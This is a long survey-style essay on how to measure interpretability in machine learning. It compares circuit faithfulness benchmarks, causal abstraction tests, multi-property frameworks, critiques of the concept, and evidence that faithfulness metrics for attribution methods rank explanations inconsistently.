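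Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on much larger models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, but these 2026 checks rely mainly on Gemma-2-2B, a model from 2024. It is therefore unclear how well the metrics work on today's largest models. Another 2026 result, described earlier, is not encouraging for such tools in general, because access to three tools that read Gemma-3's internal activity did not help a stronger language model predict Gemma-3's behaviour.

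### Circuits

Knowing a network's features does not explain how it uses them. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that is thought to carry out a particular task. A common example of such a task is completing the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". To test a proposed circuit, researchers disable everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains.

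Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, standardise this test in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. If *m* measures how strongly the network prefers one name to the other, then

faithfulness = [*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)] / [*m*(whole network) − *m*(nothing)],

where "nothing" means that every part is disabled. A score of 1 means that the circuit shows the same preference as the whole network. To disable a part, they replace its activation with the one it has for a counterfactual input, such as the same sentence with the names swapped. The part then takes a value that really occurs in the network, which avoids some of the problems of greying out pixels.

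The whole network is a perfectly faithful circuit of itself, so a measure of circuit quality also has to account for size. Mueller and colleagues compute faithfulness for circuits with between 0.1% and 100% of the network's connections and plot it against size. The area under this curve rewards methods that find the parts that help with the task. The area between the curve and 1, where 0 is best, also rewards finding the parts that hinder the task, so it suits researchers who want to explain everything the network does.

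Good circuits are easy to tell from random ones, unlike automated descriptions of latents. For the sentence about Mary and John in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the area between the curve and 1 was 0.75 for random circuits and 0.02 or 0.03 for the best methods. On hard school science questions in Llama-3.1 8B, it was 0.74 for random circuits and 0.18 for the best method.

But circuit scores depend on how researchers disable the other parts. Suppose *m* is the sum of contributions from two parts, A and B. A adds 3 for the original sentence and −3 when the names are swapped, and B adds 1 in both cases. The proposed circuit contains only A.

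| Disabled parts receive | *m*(nothing) | *m*(circuit) | *m*(whole network) | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the value 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |
| their value for swapped names | −2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Setting B to 0 removes its constant contribution, so the circuit seems to be missing something, but swapping the names leaves B unchanged, so the circuit seems complete. The right test depends on whether the researcher wants to explain the whole preference for "Mary" or only how that preference depends on the names.

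*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) identifies six choices of this kind, including the replacement value, the size of the parts, and whether to disable parts or the connections between them. No two of the earlier studies it compares made all six choices the same way. In Mueller and colleagues' GPT-2 example, one search method had an area of 0.03 when it used counterfactual values to find the circuit and 0.29 when it used average values. They evaluated both circuits with counterfactual values, which they acknowledge favours the first. A benchmark with fixed settings makes methods comparable, but a circuit that scores well on it may score worse under other settings.

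### Testing what the parts compute

A circuit shows where a computation happens but not what it is. Causal abstraction, a theory set out in *Causal Abstraction* (2023), provides a test of whether the network and a proposed algorithm respond in the same way to internal changes. The test first requires an alignment, which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) defines as a choice of network parts for each variable in the algorithm, with a rule for translating those parts' activations into the variable's value.

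One hypothesis is that a language model adds 17 and 25 by carrying a one. To test this, Mueller and colleagues run the model on 30 + 47, which involves no carry. They then copy the activations that supposedly store the carry and insert them while the model is working on 17 + 25. If the hypothesis is right, the answer should change from 42 to 32. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that give the predicted answer.

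For the carry, their best methods reached an accuracy of 65% in the best layer for Llama-3.1 and 44% for Gemma-2. They consider the first a faint sign of success and the second no better than chance. They had more success with multiple-choice questions, where the hypothesis was that the model first works out the position of the right answer and then looks up its letter. The table shows the accuracy for the position in the best layer.

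| Parts aligned with the variable | Gemma-2 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Directions trained to fit the algorithm | 93% | 91% |
| Ordinary units | 84% | 73% |
| Sparse autoencoder latents | 65% | 65% |

The trained directions have an advantage because the search for them already uses the algorithm. The poor result for the latents is more informative, since autoencoders are supposed to improve on ordinary units.

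Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not carry a one at all, or may store it in a form that directions can't capture. If the second is true, more flexible alignments should do better. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that non-linear methods brought substantial improvements in a later competition on the same benchmark.

This success is hard to interpret, because a flexible enough alignment can make almost any network fit almost any algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves this under five assumptions: the possible inputs can be listed, every layer keeps all the information about the input, every layer can still produce any output, the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and the network solves the task. Roughly, if a layer keeps all the information, the alignment can recover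 the input, compute the algorithm's answer itself, and insert activations that produce that answer. A successful test may therefore reflect computation done by the alignment rather than by the network.

Their experiments show that such alignments can also be learned. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, flexible alignments reached 100% accuracy for Pythia models with random weights, even though these models cannot do the task. Linear alignments fit almost perfectly only after the model was fully trained.

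Sutter and colleagues point out that the proof does not guarantee that anyone can learn the alignment from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. But their experiments used held-out examples, so testing on new examples of the same kind is not enough protection. Allowing only linear alignments would prevent the problem, but there is evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, which linear alignments would miss. A sensible precaution is to fit the same kind of alignment to a random network and count only how much better the alignment does on the trained one.

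### Many valid descriptions of one network

Several descriptions of the same network may get perfect scores. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) finds that several circuits can reproduce a network's behaviour without error, that one circuit can have several valid interpretations, and that several algorithms can reach an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. An algorithm can also fit several places in the same network equally well.

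Sun and Toneva explain why we should expect this. They define an interpretation as a set of variables and steps that reproduces a circuit's outputs to within a chosen error, with each variable standing for some of the circuit's parts. The circuit itself meets this definition if each part has its own variable. This interpretation is perfectly faithful, but it explains nothing. Merging parts into larger steps gives other interpretations. For the network that checks lists, "sort, then compare" and a version that spells out every comparison in the sorting are both correct, at different levels of detail.

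They measure an interpretation's level of detail by how much the networks that fit it can differ from one another, and they call this measure interpretive compression. The compression is zero when the interpretation is the circuit itself, with no freedom in how to match the parts, because only that circuit fits. It is at its maximum when the interpretation is the single step "compute the output from the input", because every circuit that gives the right outputs fits.

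The trivial interpretation makes it hard to measure interpretability as a share, because under it researchers have identified all of a network's inner working as soon as they have its weights. A percentage is meaningful only if researchers first agree on a level of detail, and Sun and Toneva's definitions do not determine which level is best. People who hold this view can reply that other sciences also have to choose a level of detail, and that a correct description of an engine need not mention atoms. But the right level then depends on the purpose of the description, so two researchers with different purposes could give the same network different scores.

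Sun and Toneva instead ask whether two networks share an interpretation, which does not require knowing what that interpretation is. They make variants of each network by altering parts outside its circuit, then check whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variant more than those of the other network. If they do only half the time, the networks are indistinguishable and their congruity score is 1. If they always do, the score is 0.

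Among the networks that check lists, four different sorting algorithms had an average congruity of 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the counting algorithms. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, the average was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two, which agrees with earlier studies of their circuits. A researcher could therefore study a Pythia model with 160 million weights to learn how one with 2.8 billion does this task. The language models in this test had at most 2.9 billion weights. To make the variants, Sun and Toneva needed the models' circuits for the task, which other researchers had already found.

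## The view that interpretability is several properties, or no measurable property

Researchers with different purposes may want different scores for the same network. Some conclude that interpretability is several properties, and they report a separate score for each. Sceptics doubt that interpretability is defined clearly enough to measure, or that anyone needs to measure it.

### Twelve properties of an explanation

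Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, object to treating interpretability as either present or absent. They drew up twelve properties, in three groups, from earlier writing on what makes a good explanation. They use "correctness" to mean faithfulness and "coherence" to mean plausibility.

| Group | Property | What it concerns | Example of a metric |
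|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness | How faithful the explanation is to the model | How fast the output falls as a program removes features, most important first |
| Content | Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers | Share of inputs on which a small tree that imitates a network gives the network's output |
| Content | Consistency | Whether identical inputs get identical explanations | Overlap between the important features of networks trained from different random starting points |
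| Content | Continuity | Whether similar inputs get similar explanations | Similarity of the explanations before and after adding a little noise to the input |
| Content | Contrastivity | Whether the explanation separates this output from others | Distance between the heatmaps for two classes |
| Content | Covariate complexity | Whether the explanation uses features that people understand | Overlap between a learned image part and a labelled one, such as a beak |
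| Presentation | Compactness | The size of the explanation | Number of features or rules |
| Presentation | Composition | Its format and organisation | Similarity of generated pictures to real ones |
| Presentation | Confidence | Whether it gives accurate information about uncertainty | Correlation between the stated uncertainty and the model's accuracy |
| User | Context | Its relevance to the user's needs | Cost to the user of making a suggested change, which is infinite for "become younger" |
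| User | Coherence | Its agreement with what people already believe | Overlap between a heatmap and a box that people drew |
| User | Controllability | Whether the user can adjust it | Gain in the accuracy of explanations after user feedback |

Completeness can refer to the model's reasoning or only to its outputs. A full list of a network's weights completely describes its reasoning, while a small decision tree that imitates the network may completely describe only its outputs. Nauta and colleagues, like Rudin, warn that an explanation that matches a model's outputs is not guaranteed to be correct. They cite a proof that, for any classifier, it is possible to construct another with the same outputs but arbitrarily manipulated heatmaps.

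A single deletion curve can measure three of the twelve properties. The faster the curve falls compared with removing features in random order, the more correct the explanation is. The explanation is complete if the model's decision has changed by the time all the features marked as important have been removed. The number of features removed before the decision changes measures compactness. An explanation that highlights one relevant pixel could be correct but would probably be incomplete. Highlighting the whole picture would make it complete, but it would probably be wrong about which pixels matter most.

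Using the list also means taking a side in disputes between the other views. One version of consistency requires two models to get the same explanation if they give the same output for every input. If two networks check lists with perfect accuracy, one by sorting and the other by looking for duplicates, they would then need identical explanations, even though mechanistic interpretability researchers want to find this difference. Nauta and colleagues apply the requirement mainly to methods that use only inputs and outputs, but they also cite an argument for extending it to methods that use the model's internals.

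A profile describes an explanation method and its explanations, so a network explained in two ways has two profiles. A profile describes the model itself only if the model is its own explanation, as a short list of rules is.

### Which properties researchers measured

Nauta and colleagues searched the titles of papers from twelve computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020 for words such as "explain" and "interpretable". They found 606 papers, of which 361 met their criteria and 312 introduced an explanation method. A third of these 312 papers supported their method only by showing examples. At least one quantitative measure was reported in 58%, and 22% included a study with users, though fewer than a quarter of those studies involved experts in the field where the method would be used.

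 Some papers did both. The share with quantitative measures rose slightly over the period, while the share with user studies stayed at around 20%.

Of the 181 papers with quantitative measures, 129 measured only one or two of the twelve properties, and none measured more than six. Papers that measured a single property most often chose coherence, which cannot show whether a plausible explanation is faithful. Only two papers in the whole collection tested information about confidence, and only two measured the effect of user feedback.

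### Comparing two profiles

Nauta and colleagues suggest drawing a method's profile as a radar chart, with one axis for each property. The chart shows the method's strengths and weaknesses, but it often can't show which of two methods is better.

Suppose method A scores 0.9 for correctness and typically uses 14 features in an explanation, while method B scores 0.6 and uses 4. Both are better than a method that scores 0.5 and uses 15 features. But A is more correct and B is more compact, so neither is better than the other on both properties. A ranking that leaves some pairs unranked is called a partial order.

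Ranking A and B requires weights. If compactness is 1 − (number of features)/20, A scores 0.3 and B scores 0.8. With a weight of *w* on correctness and 1 − *w* on compactness, the totals are

A: 0.9*w* + 0.3(1 − *w*) = 0.3 + 0.6*w*,

B: 0.6*w* + 0.8(1 − *w*) = 0.8 − 0.2*w*.

A wins if *w* is above 0.625, and B wins if it is below. Even agreement on the weights would not settle the matter, because compactness has no natural scale. Dividing by 100 features instead of 20 reverses the ranking at equal weights:

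| Method | Correctness | Features | Average, dividing by 20 | Average, dividing by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 14 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| B | 0.6 | 4 | 0.70 | 0.78 |

With twelve properties, it is even less likely that either of two methods will beat the other on all of them. If each comparison were an independent coin toss, this would happen in only about one in 2,000 pairs. Real properties are not independent, but some of them conflict. Nauta and colleagues describe completeness and compactness as near opposites, and point out that coherence can conflict with correctness when a model reasons in ways people don't expect.

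They accept any trade-off that has a good enough justification. One proposal they cite is to make explanations correct and complete first and simplify them for users afterwards, which in effect gives priority to correctness and completeness. They also hope for minimum standards. These would avoid having to weight the properties, but someone would have to choose the thresholds, and the standards wouldn't rank two methods that both passed. A hospital and a bank could reasonably make different choices, so "more interpretable" would mean something different in each.

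### Different aims under one word

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) argues that interpretability is not a single concept. Many papers had called their models interpretable without defining the word, and Lipton thought such claims might have a "quasi-scientific character".

Lipton finds five aims behind the demand for interpretability. People want to trust a model, to find possible causes in the data, to know whether the model will work under new conditions, to get useful information for their own decisions, and to check that the model's decisions are fair. Accuracy on test data doesn't fully capture any of these aims, and a model can serve one and fail another. For example, the credit-scoring company FICO used logistic regression and gave interpretability as a reason, but people can raise their scores by requesting higher credit limits, which makes them no better at repaying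 loans. Being able to read the model does not prevent this and may help people do it.

Models can also be transparent in three ways:

- A person can work through the whole model in a reasonable time. Lipton calls this simulatability, but it is stricter than being able to predict the outputs.
- Each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning, which Lipton calls decomposability.
- The training algorithm is well understood, for instance because there is a proof that it reaches a unique solution. Lipton calls this algorithmic transparency.

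The common claim that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks is therefore true only in some senses. Linear models are more algorithmically transparent. But a linear model with thousands of features is harder to work through than a small network, and one that needs heavily processed features to match a network's accuracy may have weights that are hard to interpret. Weights on ordinary features can also be misleading. For example, the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immunity.

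Lipton treats explanations added after training as a separate kind of interpretability. People are interpretable only in this way, since they can give reasons for a decision but can't show how their brains reached it.

None of this rules out measurement. Lipton concludes that any claim about interpretability should come with a specific definition, and that a paper offering explanations should state their purpose and show that they achieve it. Researchers who count rules or test predictions can follow this advice, as long as they don't present the result as a measure of interpretability in general. Some recent work follows it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls interpretability ill-defined and sorts models by Lipton's three kinds of transparency. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, proposes a finer division, based on which part of machine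 learning needs explaining and which part does the explaining.

### Meeting the aims without interpretability

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, questions whether there is a black box problem to solve. Krishnan first argues that "interpretability" and related words have no precise meaning for algorithms, so nobody can tell whether a formal definition captures the concept. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also called *Against Interpretability*, gives an example of the confusion. Someone who asks a person to justify an answer doesn't want an account of which neurons fired. Similarly, tracing the path from a network's input to its output may explain what caused the output without showing that it was justified.

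Krishnan's second argument is that interpretability is usually a means to something else, such as justification or non-discrimination, and that there may be other ways to achieve those goals. For example, an auditor can compare a loan model's error rates for men and women without explaining its decisions. Treating the lack of interpretability as the problem leads people to overlook such solutions. *EIS II*, a post by an interpretability researcher, also calls interpretability "a means to an end" and advises against favouring its methods over simpler tools.

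This argument is strongest when people already know what to test for. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real, and a test on similar records would have confirmed it, because these patients had received more aggressive treatment. But if a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, it might have withheld the treatment that lowered these patients' risk. A doctor who saw how the model used asthma could spot the danger even without anticipating it. Krishnan's position leaves room for such cases. According to Pedeferri, Krishnan's paper does not claim to make a decisive case for abandoning the concept of interpretability.

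### Different audiences

Zhou and Danks (2020), in *Different “Intelligibility” for Different Folks*, argue that what counts as understanding a system depends on a person's goals. They use "intelligibility" to cover interpretability and related terms, and they distinguish three groups. Take a face recognition system:

- People affected by the system can at most change its inputs. Someone it identifies needs to know what would have changed the result, such as different lighting.
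- Users run the system on photographs. They need to know what an identification means and under what conditions it is reliable, but not how the system works inside.
- Engineers need to know the internal processes, because their goal is to change or improve them.

For people affected by a system, it is enough to know that it computes *x*² − *y*². An engineer also needs to know how, since a program could get the same result by computing (*x* + *y*)(*x* − *y*). Zhou and Danks thought that queries with altered inputs could make even a deep network intelligible to the people it affects, but that such networks were almost never intelligible to engineers. Researchers have since found circuits in deep networks for some narrow tasks, so the claim about engineers now needs some qualification.

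These groups are defined by people's goals rather than their jobs, and one person can move between them. Zhou and Danks also reject questionnaires about how well people feel they understand a system, because that feeling may not match the knowledge their goals require. Someone who has learned from experience when to rely on the system understands it in the relevant sense, even if they cannot put that knowledge into words.

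They accept that a false statement can therefore make a system more intelligible. A simplified account that is wrong only about conditions a user never meets may help that user more than an accurate one. Researchers who score explanations against the model would count the same simplification as an error.

### The user as a variable

The textbook chapter *Interpretability* says interpretability is hard to define mathematically and instead offers informal definitions, such as how well a person can understand the cause of a decision. Barbiero and colleagues cite Murphy's *Probabilistic Machine Learning* (2023) for the stronger claim that no universal mathematical definition of interpretability exists or ever will. One reason for this view is that interpretability depends on the user and the task.

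In January 2026, Barbiero and colleagues replied that a general definition can include the user as a variable, as theirs does in three of its four conditions. This is a good answer to the argument based on differences between users. For example, a definition of a well-fitting shoe has to mention the wearer's foot, but it can still apply to everyone.

However, applying Barbiero and colleagues' definition requires knowing which kinds of model the user can reason about. In their example, they stipulate that a student thinks in weighted sums. For a real doctor or loan applicant, someone would have to find this out by experiment. They also allow that future research may reveal properties that require further conditions. They have shown that interpretability can have a universal definition even though it depends on the user, but not that theirs is the right one.

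The reply meets Lipton's demand for a specific definition, but it does not unify the different aims. A model could satisfy all four conditions and still discriminate, or rely on a correlation that will not hold next year. None of the conditions concerns whether training will reach a unique solution, and the definition excludes ordinary attributions, which Lipton would count as another kind of interpretability. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that an explanation's fit to a model is well-defined, a narrower claim that could be true even if interpretability as a whole is not well-defined.

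Barbiero and colleagues partly answer Krishnan's first argument. They try to show that their conditions imply properties other authors have asked for, such as sparsity, and they call on researchers to check this systematically. If this succeeds, it would show that their definition fits the existing literature, though Krishnan doubts that the literature has a clear concept to fit. They do not answer Krishnan's second argument, because defining a property precisely does not show that anyone needs it.

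Zhou and Danks considered a single notion of interpretability with "free parameters" such as a person's background knowledge, but rejected it because different goals require different kinds of information. They concede, however, that engineers mostly need what the other groups need, plus more, which weakens their case. The formal approach can also resolve part of the disagreement. If a test weights inputs by how often a user meets them, a simplification's failures in conditions the user never meets do not affect the result.

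But the variable in Barbiero and colleagues' definition represents how a user thinks, not what the user wants. An engineer whom the face recognition system misidentifies has the same vocabulary and reasoning ability at work and at the police station, but needs different information in each place. Adding goals as another variable would help here, but it would not be enough for ordinary users, who need to know what the system is for and under what conditions its developers have tested it. Zhou and Danks expect users to get much of this information from design documents, and even a complete description of the model would not contain it.

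## Whether faithfulness scores agree with one another

Faithfulness metrics can rank explanations in opposite orders, even when we know the model's exact formula and nothing in the calculation is random. If they all measure faithfulness, their rankings should roughly agree. The toy model used earlier gives an example of this disagreement. It computes *s*(*x*) = 0.1 + 0.6 · max(*x*₁, *x*₂) + 0.2 · *x*₃, and we want to explain its output of 0.9 for the input (1, 1, 1).

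| Explanations | Score | Result for each | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationales {1} and {3} | Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.2 and 0.6 | {1} |
| Rationales {1} and {3} | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0 and 0.2 | {3} |
| Attributions (0.3, 0.3, 0.2) and (0, 0, 0.2) | Infidelity, removing one feature at a time (lower is better) | 0.06 and 0 | (0, 0, 0.2) |
| Attributions (0.3, 0.3, 0.2) and (0, 0, 0.2) | Infidelity, removing features 1 and 2 together (lower is better) | 0 and 0.36 | (0.3, 0.3, 0.2) |

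Feature 1 is nearly enough by itself, but another feature can replace it. Feature 3 contributes little, but it has no substitute. Each rationale therefore does better on a different score, and both results are correct.

The two infidelity results use the same formula and differ only in which features are removed. The attribution (0, 0, 0.2) implies that removing feature 1, feature 2, or both changes nothing. This is correct for either feature alone, but removing both lowers the output by 0.6.

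Shanklin and colleagues call two metrics rank-non-equivalent if they rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders for at least one model and input. They construct a model with four features and three attributions, where infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each rank a different attribution best. This example proves that reversals can happen, but finding out how common they are on real networks requires experiments.

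### Testing the metrics for reliability

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed their tests from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement. They treat attribution methods as a set of psychological tests and each image as an examiner who gives the whole set. The metric supplies the marks. If it is reliable, different examiners should rank the tests in a similar order. Krippendorff's alpha measures how far they do:

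α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance).

It is 1 if the metric ranks the methods identically for every image and 0 if the rankings agree no more than random ones would.

They tested one network on the 10,000 small test images of CIFAR-10, using four attribution methods and an edge detector that ignores the network. Two metrics measure how far the output falls as pixels are removed, one starting with the most important pixels and the other with the least important. Another removes single pixels and correlates each fall with the pixel's attribution. The highest alpha was 0.48, for removing the 100 most important pixels and replacing them with the average colour. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. This alpha fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, which was easy to rank, and to 0.13 when the replacement colours were also random. For the single-pixel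 metric, alpha was never above 0.18.

A metric can have a low alpha without being faulty, since one method may really be better at explaining frogs and another at explaining ships. But a low alpha does make average scores a poor guide to which method will best explain a new image. In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) studied attributions that show which features make a model uncertain, and obtained more consistent rankings from most of their eight metrics. These metrics cover several properties besides faithfulness, and the researchers still conclude that no single metric is enough.

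The average scores in the CIFAR-10 experiment also conflicted. Gradient × input, which multiplies each pixel by its gradient, was the best method when the most important pixels were removed first and replaced with the average colour. It was the worst when the least important pixels were removed first, while the edge detector was among the best. Tomsett and colleagues suggest two causes. Edge detectors give low values to large patches of uniform colour, and replacing such patches with the average colour removes little information. Gradient × input also produces negative attributions, so removing the "least important" pixels first meant starting with the most negative ones, not those closest to zero. The network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, so removing pixels with negative attributions could raise its output very little on those images. On the 1,600 images where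 its confidence was at most 80%, the methods with negative attributions did better than random removal.

Tomsett and colleagues stress that their results come from a single network and show only that such metrics can be unreliable. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, tested more metrics on more networks. They begin with a similar conflict: one faithfulness metric ranked plain gradients best of three methods and another ranked them worst. They argue that without ground truth, researchers cannot check whether a metric is valid, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to, but can still check whether it is reliable.

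The MetaQuantus software tests a metric by changing either the input or the network's weights. Minor changes leave the predicted class the same, so the metric's scores and rankings should hardly move. Disruptive changes alter the predicted class, so the scores should get clearly worse. The overall result is the average of four parts, each between 0 and 1. On ImageNet, pixel flipping, which resembles deletion, got 0.70 and faithfulness correlation got 0.48. None of the ten metrics reached 1.

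A metric can't realistically score a perfect 1, though. One of the four parts is the average p-value of a statistical test that compares a metric's scores before and after minor changes. If the scores differ only by random noise, p-values average about 0.5, so a metric that was perfect on the other three parts would get about 0.88 overall.

The rankings are more informative. After minor changes, about 71% of the methods' ranks stayed the same under pixel flipping, but only 33% to 34% did under faithfulness correlation. With three methods, a random reordering would leave a third of the ranks unchanged on average, so the rankings from faithfulness correlation were no more stable than chance in this test, perhaps because the metric removes random sets of pixels. Stable rankings also don't show that a metric measures faithfulness, since every rank stayed the same under a metric that measures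 only how concentrated a heatmap is.

### Comparing many metrics

Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) published the largest comparison in computer vision, *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. They evaluated 17 explanation methods with 20 metrics, 11 of them for faithfulness, on images, three-dimensional scans, and point clouds, which represent an object's shape as a set of points. In total, they examined 7,560 combinations of method, metric, dataset and network. The table gives some of their faithfulness rankings for images, where 1 is the best of 17. The last column averages the ranks from all 11 faithfulness metrics.

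| Method | Faithfulness correlation | Region perturbation | Deletion | ROAD | Infidelity | Average of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 2 | 3 | 15 | 8 | 14 | 9.3 |
| Raw attention | 15 | 13 | 10 | 6 | 1 | 9.4 |
| LIME | 14 | 16 | 17 | 10 | 16 | 14.7 |

The metrics mostly agree that LIME does badly on images, but a researcher could present occlusion as one of the best methods or one of the worst, depending on the metric they chose. Klein and colleagues also tested whether the ranks each method received varied less than random ranks would. Across all the image metrics, including those for stability and concentration, the ranks varied less than random ones in a large majority of cases for three methods based on Shapley values, but in only about 27% of cases for occlusion and three other methods.

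Part of the disagreement comes from how the metrics alter images. Occlusion measures importance by covering a square of the image. Region perturbation also replaces whole regions, so it tends to favour occlusion, while metrics that remove individual pixels rank occlusion much lower. Pixel flipping, insertion and deletion give similar rankings, but ROAD, whose replacements look more natural, is negatively correlated with them. The first three may therefore agree as much because they share a weakness, the use of unnatural images, as because they can detect faithfulness.

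The same name can also refer to different metrics. The metric that Klein and colleagues call sufficiency checks whether inputs with the same explanation also get the same predicted label, rather than keeping a rationale and removing everything else. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, they found that samples of 50 to 100 images almost never included enough images with the same label to compute the metric properly.

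Klein and colleagues doubt their three complexity metrics, even though the metrics agreed almost perfectly. All three treat each pixel separately, so they rate a heatmap with one compact blob as more complex than one with a few scattered dots, although people would probably find the blob easier to take in. Agreement is weak evidence that metrics are valid when the metrics share an assumption.

*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, October 2026) reports more encouraging results. It applied 17 metrics to 13 explanation methods for models that read documents such as forms and receipts. Five faithfulness metrics, including sufficiency and faithfulness correlation, correlated strongly with one another across eight datasets and four models. Another, sensitivity-n, correlated moderately with the other metrics (about 0.5 to 0.65). Infidelity and monotonicity did not correlate with any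 of them.

The two exceptions, monotonicity and infidelity, could not rank methods in this setting, so we can learn little about faithfulness from their lack of correlation. Monotonicity is a yes-or-no test of whether the output changes steadily in one direction, and a little noise made almost every explanation fail. Infidelity gave almost every method nearly the same score.

The strong agreement among the other metrics may partly come from the shared set-up. Saifullah and colleagues grouped features into words and image patches and used the same replacement values throughout, after testing which values disturbed the models least. They also used these groups and values to compute the explanations. Occlusion scored as the most faithful method, as we would expect if metrics give higher scores to methods that work in a similar way to the metrics themselves.

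Measured agreement also depends on whether results are pooled. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) introduces a metric that turns an explanation into a predictor and tests it on new data. The paper reports that the metric's correlation with infidelity is 0.12 when all results are pooled, but 0.43 when the four explanation methods are ranked separately within each of 1,040 combinations of dataset, model and data split. For the metric called faithfulness correlation, the figure falls from 0.63 to 0.45. The separate rankings are more relevant to someone choosing a method for a particular model, because pooling also mixes in differences between datasets and models.

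### Three readings of disagreement

Measurement error is the simplest explanation for the disagreement, and it clearly explains some of it, such as the failure of monotonicity on documents, but it cannot explain the reversals in the toy model, where every number is exact. If the metrics are all meant to measure the same quantity, better procedures should reduce the error and bring the scores closer together. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) takes this approach by changing how networks are trained to raise Krippendorff's alpha. That could make a benchmark more consistent, but it doesn't help someone who has to explain a network already in use.

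Alternatively, the metrics may measure different things under one name. One researcher might call an explanation faithful if the network's internal computation runs through the features it names, while another might require only that removing those features lowers the output. Better measurement would not reconcile these standards. Tomsett and colleagues lean towards this reading, concluding that their metrics were not necessarily measuring the same concept. If they are right, researchers should name and report the concepts separately.

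Shanklin and colleagues defend a third reading, that faithfulness is one concept but an incomplete one. They describe a score as three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to judge each comparison, and how to combine the judgements. In symbols,

Faith(*e*; *x*, *s*) = 𝒜 over *ω* ~ *ν* of ℓ(*ω*; *s*),

where *e* is the explanation, *ν* is the distribution from which the comparisons *ω* are drawn, ℓ is the rule for judging each one, and 𝒜 is the rule for combining them. Each comparison determines an altered input *x*′, and the judgement may use the model only through *s*(*x*) and *s*(*x*′). They rewrite eight existing scores in this form, with signs reversed where necessary so that higher is always better. Each rewritten score ranks explanations exactly as the original does. Five of them are enough to show the pattern:

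| Score | Altered input *x*′ | Judgement | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | *x* minus a random perturbation | −(observed fall − predicted fall)² | average |
| Faithfulness correlation | *x* with a random set of features replaced | the observed fall, paired with the sum of the removed features' attributions | correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | *x* without the rationale | *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x*′) | only one comparison |
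| Sufficiency | the rationale alone | *s*(*x*′) − *s*(*x*) | only one comparison |
| Insertion | the top-ranked features alone, for several numbers of features | *s*(*x*′) | average |

This helps explain the toy reversals. The two infidelity results use the same rules for judging and combining, and differ only in their comparisons. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness differ in both the altered input and the direction of the judgement.

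Shanklin and colleagues argue that every score checks an explanation against the model's outputs, so these differences are not rival concepts. The formulas define different quantities, and calculating them more precisely would not make them equal, so the differences are not measurement errors either. They also argue from the ambiguity of explanations, described earlier. The rationale {1} is accurate if it means "feature 1 is nearly enough" and inaccurate if it means "the model needs feature 1", so the requirement to be faithful is incomplete until someone decides how to read the explanation.

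That last argument is convincing for rationales and attributions. The argument from the formulas is weaker, because its conclusion is partly built into the framework. The framework covers only scores that compare a fixed model's outputs on different inputs, which excludes ROAR and any test of the network's internal computation, so it is unsurprising that the remaining scores share a standard. Different formulas also do not rule out measurement error, since two thermometers can work on different physical principles and both be attempts to measure temperature.

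*Back to the Baseline* shows that the choice of replacement for removed features can change how attribution methods rank. It can be hard to tell whether such a change is an error or reflects a difference in what is being measured. If grey and blurred pixels are both meant to simulate missing information, the change is an error, but if the user wants to know how the input differs from a particular alternative, the replacement is part of the question. Shanklin and colleagues accept that such choices can belong to either case.

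### Averaging ranks or choosing a score

Because metrics disagree, Klein and colleagues use many of them. They rank the methods on each metric, which avoids mixing scores with different scales, and then report each method's average rank, median rank and spread of ranks. The spread is essential because the average can hide disagreement between metrics. In the table above, occlusion and raw attention have almost the same average rank, but raw attention ranks first on infidelity and fifteenth on faithfulness correlation, while occlusion ranks fourteenth on infidelity and second on faithfulness correlation.

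Averaging ranks across metrics makes most sense if the metrics disagree because of independent measurement errors, which tend to cancel out. But metrics with similar mechanisms tend to make similar errors, and each one counts fully toward the average. If we keep deletion but leave out pixel flipping and insertion as near-duplicates, the average rank changes from 9.3 to 8.2 for occlusion and from 9.4 to 9.8 for raw attention. And if the metrics measure different properties, the average doesn't measure any of them.

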